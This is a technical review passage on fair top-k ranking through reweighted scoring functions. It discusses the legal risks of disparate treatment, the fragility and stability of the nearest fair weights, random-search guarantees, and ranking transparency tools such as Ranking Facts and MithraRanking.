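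The new methods also solve a narrower problem, since they handle only limits on how many members of a group appear in the top k, and they return any fair weights within a chosen range rather than the nearest ones. This range gives a stricter test of whether small changes to the weights can make a ranking fair. With six COMPAS attributes and African Americans required to make up 40% to 60% of the top 50, Cai found fair weights for only 8 of 44 unfair proposals when each weight could move by up to 0.05, and for 18 when each could move by up to 0.075.

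The constraint was even harder to satisfy on the exam data, because women trailed men on every attribute and reweighting can do little for such a group. Women were 25.5% of the candidates, but for 45 of the 48 unfair proposals, no weights within ±0.05 of the proposed ones put even 9% women in the top 100.

### Does reweighting avoid disparate treatment?

The admissions officer could instead keep equal weights and set a lower cutoff for women. Asudeh and colleagues say this is illegal in many jurisdictions because it is disparate treatment, the explicit use of a protected characteristic to make decisions. Leaving the ranking alone risks disparate impact, where an outwardly neutral rule harms one group more often than others. A small change in the weights still applies one formula to everyone, and they argue that it may be legally preferable.

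One objection is that the officer chose the formula for its effect on a group. In the five-candidate example, a department could keep equal weights and reserve one of the two jobs for the protected group. It would then hire t2 and t3, the same pair that the nearest fair weights select, and in both cases t4 would lose a job because of the constraint.

Cai cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case, as a warning about intervening after scoring, as do Zehlike and colleagues. New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. In 2009 the Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

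The case may also count against some uses of reweighting. An officer who ranks this year's applicants, counts the women and then changes the weights is reacting to group results too. Setting the weights in advance using representative data, which the fairness paper also proposes, is safer. The Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone.

US courts have accepted some neutral criteria adopted with diversity in mind. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a race-blind admissions policy at Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia that opponents said was designed to change the school's racial mix, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. But in April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not repeal the statutes, but it weakened one legal reason for reweighting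 without reducing the risk of a disparate-treatment claim.

### Who gains, and what the attributes measure

Zehlike and colleagues classify score-based ranking methods by what each method changes. Some adjust candidates' scores before ranking, for example to undo an assumed bias, and others reorder the finished list to meet a quota. The fairness paper's method changes the scoring function. Zehlike and colleagues find that it doesn't depend on any view of why groups score differently, because the oracle can encode any constraint. A producer can use it whether they think the scores are accurate or that the scores understate one group's ability.

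Reweighting applies one formula to everyone, so nobody loses a place to someone with a lower score under that formula, as can happen with some quota methods. In a 2023 tutorial, Zehlike and colleagues give an example with twelve candidates and four places, in which the selection must include two people of each gender and at least one of each race. The selection that meets these quotas with the highest total score includes the two best white men, but it passes over women who scored 16 and 15 in favour of women who scored 10 and 6.

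The constraint does not specify which members of the group should benefit. Among the five candidates, t3 gets the second job at the nearest fair weights, but t5 would get it if the department turned the ray about 1° further. Separate minimums for women and for Black candidates can also be met without selecting any Black women, unless the producer adds a check for them.

New weights also cannot correct a misleading attribute. The survey gives the example of SAT scores, which overstate the potential of students who can afford a lot of test preparation and understate that of students who cannot. Reducing the SAT's weight reduces the effect of this error, but it cannot distinguish a coached applicant from an uncoached one with the same scores and grades.

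An example in *Responsible Scoring Mechanisms Through Function Sampling* (Asudeh, 2019) shows the same limit. An estate agency assigns its agents to Chicago and Detroit at random, then promotes the best three of six on sales and customer satisfaction. With equal weights, all three work in Chicago. To include someone from Detroit, satisfaction needs more weight than sales, about 52% of the total. Because of an arithmetic error, the paper instead reports that weights of 1.1 for sales and 0.9 for satisfaction are enough.

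Since the assignment was random, Chicago's higher sales may well reflect the local market. The owner could correct for this directly by comparing each agent's sales with their office's average, which no choice of weights on the original figures can do. But the score would then use group membership, which is harmless for offices but would bring back the problem of disparate treatment for sex or race.

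## Whether the nearest fair ranking is also stable

If the proposed weights give an unfair ranking, the nearest fair weights lie where at least two items tie. As the ray through the proposed weights turns towards any fair weight vector, the ranking becomes fair somewhere along the way, and the weights at that point are at least as close to the proposal as that fair vector is. The nearest fair weights therefore lie on the border of a satisfactory region. The fairness oracle's answer depends only on the ranking, so it can change only where the ranking does. Asudeh and colleagues point out in the fairness paper that every such border must consist of ordering exchanges, where items have equal scores. Any step from the nearest fair weights back towards the proposal makes the ranking unfair again.

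With two attributes, the 2019 algorithm returns exactly this border. With three or more, the program returns the function it stored for a grid cell. That function may lie well inside a satisfactory region, but the program does not check its distance from the border.

When items tie, fairness depends on how the producer orders them. In the five-candidate example, t3 and t4 tie for the second job at 50.19°. Asudeh and colleagues break ties by item identifier in the stability paper. If the lower identifier ranks first, t3 gets the job and the fairness constraint holds. If the department instead breaks ties by aptitude, t4 gets the job and the constraint fails. The department could always favour the protected candidate in a tie, but it would then be deciding by group membership, which reweighting was supposed to avoid.

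Rounding can also undo the repair. The exact border weights are 5/11 for aptitude and 6/11 for experience. If they are rounded to 0.455 and 0.545, t4 scores 0.6891 and t3 scores 0.6890, so the department hires t2 and t4 as before. Rounding to 0.45 and 0.55 errs in the other direction and keeps the ranking fair.

Small changes in the data have the same effect. If t3's experience were 0.77 instead of 0.78, t4 would keep second place until t5 overtook it at 50.53°. The border would move there, and the old border weights would fail. This matters because the fairness paper proposes choosing weights on representative data, on the assumption that they will stay fair until the distribution changes substantially. That is reasonable for weights well inside a satisfactory region, but a new sample will move the border one way or the other, so weights exactly on it are about as likely to fail as to pass.

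### What the repair does to stability

Just past 50.19°, the ranking is t2, t3, t4, t5, t1. It lasts only until t4 and t5 swap at 50.53°, so its stability is about 0.004, compared with 0.088 for the ranking that equal weights produce. The top-2 set {t2, t3} lasts until 51.34° and has a stability of 0.013. Every ranking from 50.19° to 90° is fair, and this range covers 0.44 of the weight space.

These figures differ because each depends on different swaps. Any swap changes the full ranking, but only a swap between second and third place changes who is hired, and the ranking becomes unfair only if both protected candidates drop out of the top two. An auditor checking compliance would care most about the 0.44, while t3, who could lose the job to t5 after a turn of about one degree, would care about the 0.013. The 0.44 also overstates how safe the border weights are, because all of that space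 lies on one side of them. Within half a degree of the border in either direction, only half the weights are fair.

The department can buy more stability by moving further from its original weights:

| Aptitude / experience | Turn from equal weights | Hired | Stability of full ranking | Distance from unfair weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 / 0.500 | 0° | t2, t4 | 0.088 | already unfair |
| 0.454 / 0.546 | 5.3° | t2, t3 | 0.004 | under 0.1° |
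| 0.449 / 0.551 | 5.8° | t2, t3 | 0.009 | 0.6° |
| 0.404 / 0.596 | 10.9° | t2, t5 | 0.101 | 5.7° |

The last row uses weights from the middle of the next wide region. This doubles the angle by which the weights change, but the resulting ranking is slightly more stable than the original. Measured with equal weights, the combined score of the two people hired is only 0.01 lower than for the nearest repair, though t5 now gets the job that t3 would have had.

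The nearest fair ranking is not always unstable, however. If t5 were the only protected candidate, the nearest fair weights would again lie on a tie, at 51.34°, but the ranking just beyond it has a stability of 0.101. The border argument shows that the weights are fragile, but the ranking's stability, the share of the weight space that produces it, depends on how far away the next exchange is.

If a producer only needs the ranking to stay fair, the fix is simple for two attributes. The program already stores the borders of the satisfactory regions, so it could move each border inwards by a chosen margin before searching. With a margin of 2°, it would return 52.19° for the department. If the ray then turned back by 0.85°, the ranking would still be fair, but t5 would lose the job to t3.

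### Minimising lost score instead of distance

In *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026), Cai makes the border argument against the 2019 method and a later one by Hao Liu and colleagues. Both methods minimise a distance between weight vectors, which Cai says makes their results "inherently unstable", and neither handles ties properly.

Cai instead minimises utility loss, the share of total score, measured with the original weights, that the producer loses by selecting the fair top k rather than the original one. All weights that select the same top k have the same utility loss, so the producer can use any of them. Cai picks weights away from the edges of this set. With two attributes, the program takes the midpoint of the range. With more, it solves a linear program that maximises the smallest margin to any boundary.

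This finds a safe point within a region but does not search for a large region. Cai proves that, with two attributes, moving further from the proposal in one direction never reduces the utility loss. The search can therefore stop at the first fair set on each side, however narrow its range. For the five candidates, it would choose {t2, t3} and the weights in the third row of the table. Raising the weight on experience by half a percentage point would give t3's job to t5, and lowering it by the same amount would give the job to t4.

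The experiments do not show how much stability the method adds. Cai reports weight differences and utility losses, but not the margins achieved or how often a small change in the weights alters the selection. The argument for greater stability therefore depends on the geometry. The runtime figures also exclude the step that finds the stable weights.

When a fair selection exists, choosing it can reduce utility only slightly. In one test on the COMPAS data, Cai limited the shares of African Americans, men and African-American men in the top 50. When each of the six weights was allowed to change by up to 0.05, the program found fair weights for 7 of 45 unfair proposals, with a utility loss of 0.08%. When the limit was 0.075, it found them for 16, but the loss rose to 2.5%.

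Ties also make it harder to check whether a ranking is fair. Cai counts weights as fair if at least one way of breaking the ties satisfies the constraints. Suppose all candidates have the same score, so any k of them could be the top k, and the top k must include at least one member of each protected group. Deciding whether some k candidates include a member of every group is then the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Checking fairness is hard even with two attributes if the number of groups can grow with the dataset.

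The problem is much easier with few groups, because tied candidates who belong to the same groups are interchangeable. Three groups allow at most eight combinations of memberships, so the program only has to decide how many people to take from each combination. For a small k and a fixed number of groups and attributes, the check takes time proportional to the size of the dataset. Ties among many candidates are also unlikely when attributes are measured finely, though they are more plausible for counts such as juvenile offences.

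### Searching at random

The fairness paper offers a quicker search that needs no preparation. The search draws random weight vectors within a chosen angle of the proposal and returns the first fair one, or stops after a fixed number of draws. It can miss small satisfactory regions. Asudeh and colleagues partly excuse this by citing their work on stability and arguing that rankings from small regions are "unstable, and thus questionable".

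This argument conflates satisfactory regions with ranking regions. A random search tends to miss a small satisfactory region, but a large one may consist of many tiny ranking regions. Among the five candidates, fair rankings cover 44% of the quarter circle, yet one of these rankings has a stability of only 0.004. A random search will usually find fair weights when they are common, but the ranking they produce may not be stable.

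Random sampling does tend to avoid the border. If the department searched within 9° of equal weights, about 21% of draws would be fair, spread evenly between 50.19° and 54°. But chance would then decide who got the second job, which would go to t5 in about 70% of searches and to t3 in the rest.

The paper proves, as its Theorem 7, that no fixed number of draws can guarantee even a small probability of success on every dataset. The proof uses four items with two attributes:

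- a blue item at (1, 0)
- a red item at (0.95, y)
- a red item at (0.9, y)
- a red item at (0, 1)

A ranking is fair if the top two include one item of each colour. When only the first attribute counts, the blue item is first and the ranking is fair. As the second attribute gains weight, the blue item falls behind the first two red ones and never returns to the top two. It drops out of the top two at the angle whose tangent is 0.1/y, so a larger y narrows the range of angles that give a fair ranking.

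If y is set so that the slice covers 1/50,000 of the quarter circle, a search with 500 draws has at most a 500/50,000, or 1%, chance of hitting it. The same construction works for any number of draws and any target probability. It needs a very large y, about 3,200 in this case, so putting both attributes on a common scale would widen the slice. The theorem would still hold, because on that scale the first three items could instead be almost equal on the first attribute.

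If a fraction v of the search area is fair for a given dataset, the search fails when all s draws miss that fraction, which happens with probability (1 − v)^s. The paper says to expect success when v exceeds 1/s, but about 37% of searches still fail when v equals 1/s. When v is 3/s, about 5% fail.

The researchers tested the search on 6,000 COMPAS records with three attributes. They drew 100 random proposals and allowed up to 500 draws within 9° of each. For 27 proposals, the program made all 500 draws without finding a fair ranking, which took about 11 seconds. Most successful searches finished within a tenth of a second. In a smaller test with 30 proposals, the success rate rose from around 50% within 3.6° to around 90% within 18°.

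A search that finds no fair weights nearby suggests that they are rare there, though some may still exist. If they made up more than about 0.6% of the area, 500 draws would find some at least 95% of the time.

### Showing both properties to users

Stoyanovich and her colleagues have built two tools that report fairness and stability together. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* presents Ranking Facts, a web application that summarises a ranking in panels. One panel gives the weights and another reports three statistical tests of fairness. To assess stability, the tool fits a line to the scores in rank order, both for the top ten and the whole list. In the paper's example, a ranking counts as unstable if the slope is 0.25 or lower.

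The average slope measures the gaps between scores, not the share of the weight space. Taken literally, it also depends on the units of the score. For the five candidates, the slope is 0.031 with weights of 1 and 1, and 3.1 with weights of 100 and 100, although the rankings are identical. Nor can an average slope reveal a tie at the cut-off, and the nearest fair weights create a tie there.

The label's creators left the task of suggesting better weights to future work, and MithraRanking addressed it a year later. The user sets the weights, the fairness constraint and a region of interest. The system then indicates whether the ranking is fair and whether it is stable, and uses sampling to look for three alternatives: the closest fair function, the most stable ranking, and a function that is both fair and more stable than the original. Guan and colleagues acknowledge "inherent trade-offs" between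 fairness, stability and closeness to the user's choice.

The third alternative may not exist. Guan and colleagues illustrate the region of interest with a cosine similarity of 98%, which allows a turn of about 11.5°. Within that distance of equal weights, the department's original ranking has a stability of 0.35 and the most stable fair ranking has only 0.22. If the department accepts turns of up to 18°, a fair ranking is more stable than the original, at 0.25 compared with 0.22. When the system finds nothing suitable, the user can take more samples, widen the region, change the weights, relax the constraint or conclude that the dataset is a poor fit for the task.

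Stoyanovich and her co-authors treat stability as part of transparency. In the stability paper, Asudeh and colleagues argue that stability lets producers justify their method and earn consumers' trust. Stoyanovich and Howe, in *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*, describe the stability panel as showing whether small changes in the data would significantly change the order. They also recall the argument Stoyanovich made earlier with Ellen Goodman that producers are responsible for making their rankings transparent. In their 2023 tutorial, Zehlike, Stoyanovich and colleagues describe ordering exchanges as the functions "where the oracle may change its mind". They mention this as a way to narrow the search, but it also explains why the nearest fair weights are fragile.

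A fairness repair can make a ranking look manipulated. A consumer who found that the department's new ranking had a stability of 0.004 might suspect that someone had picked the weights to get a particular result. The consumer would be right, but could not tell from the stability alone whether the weights were picked to meet a fairness constraint or to favour t3. To justify the ranking, the department would have to publish the constraint and its original weights alongside the new ones.
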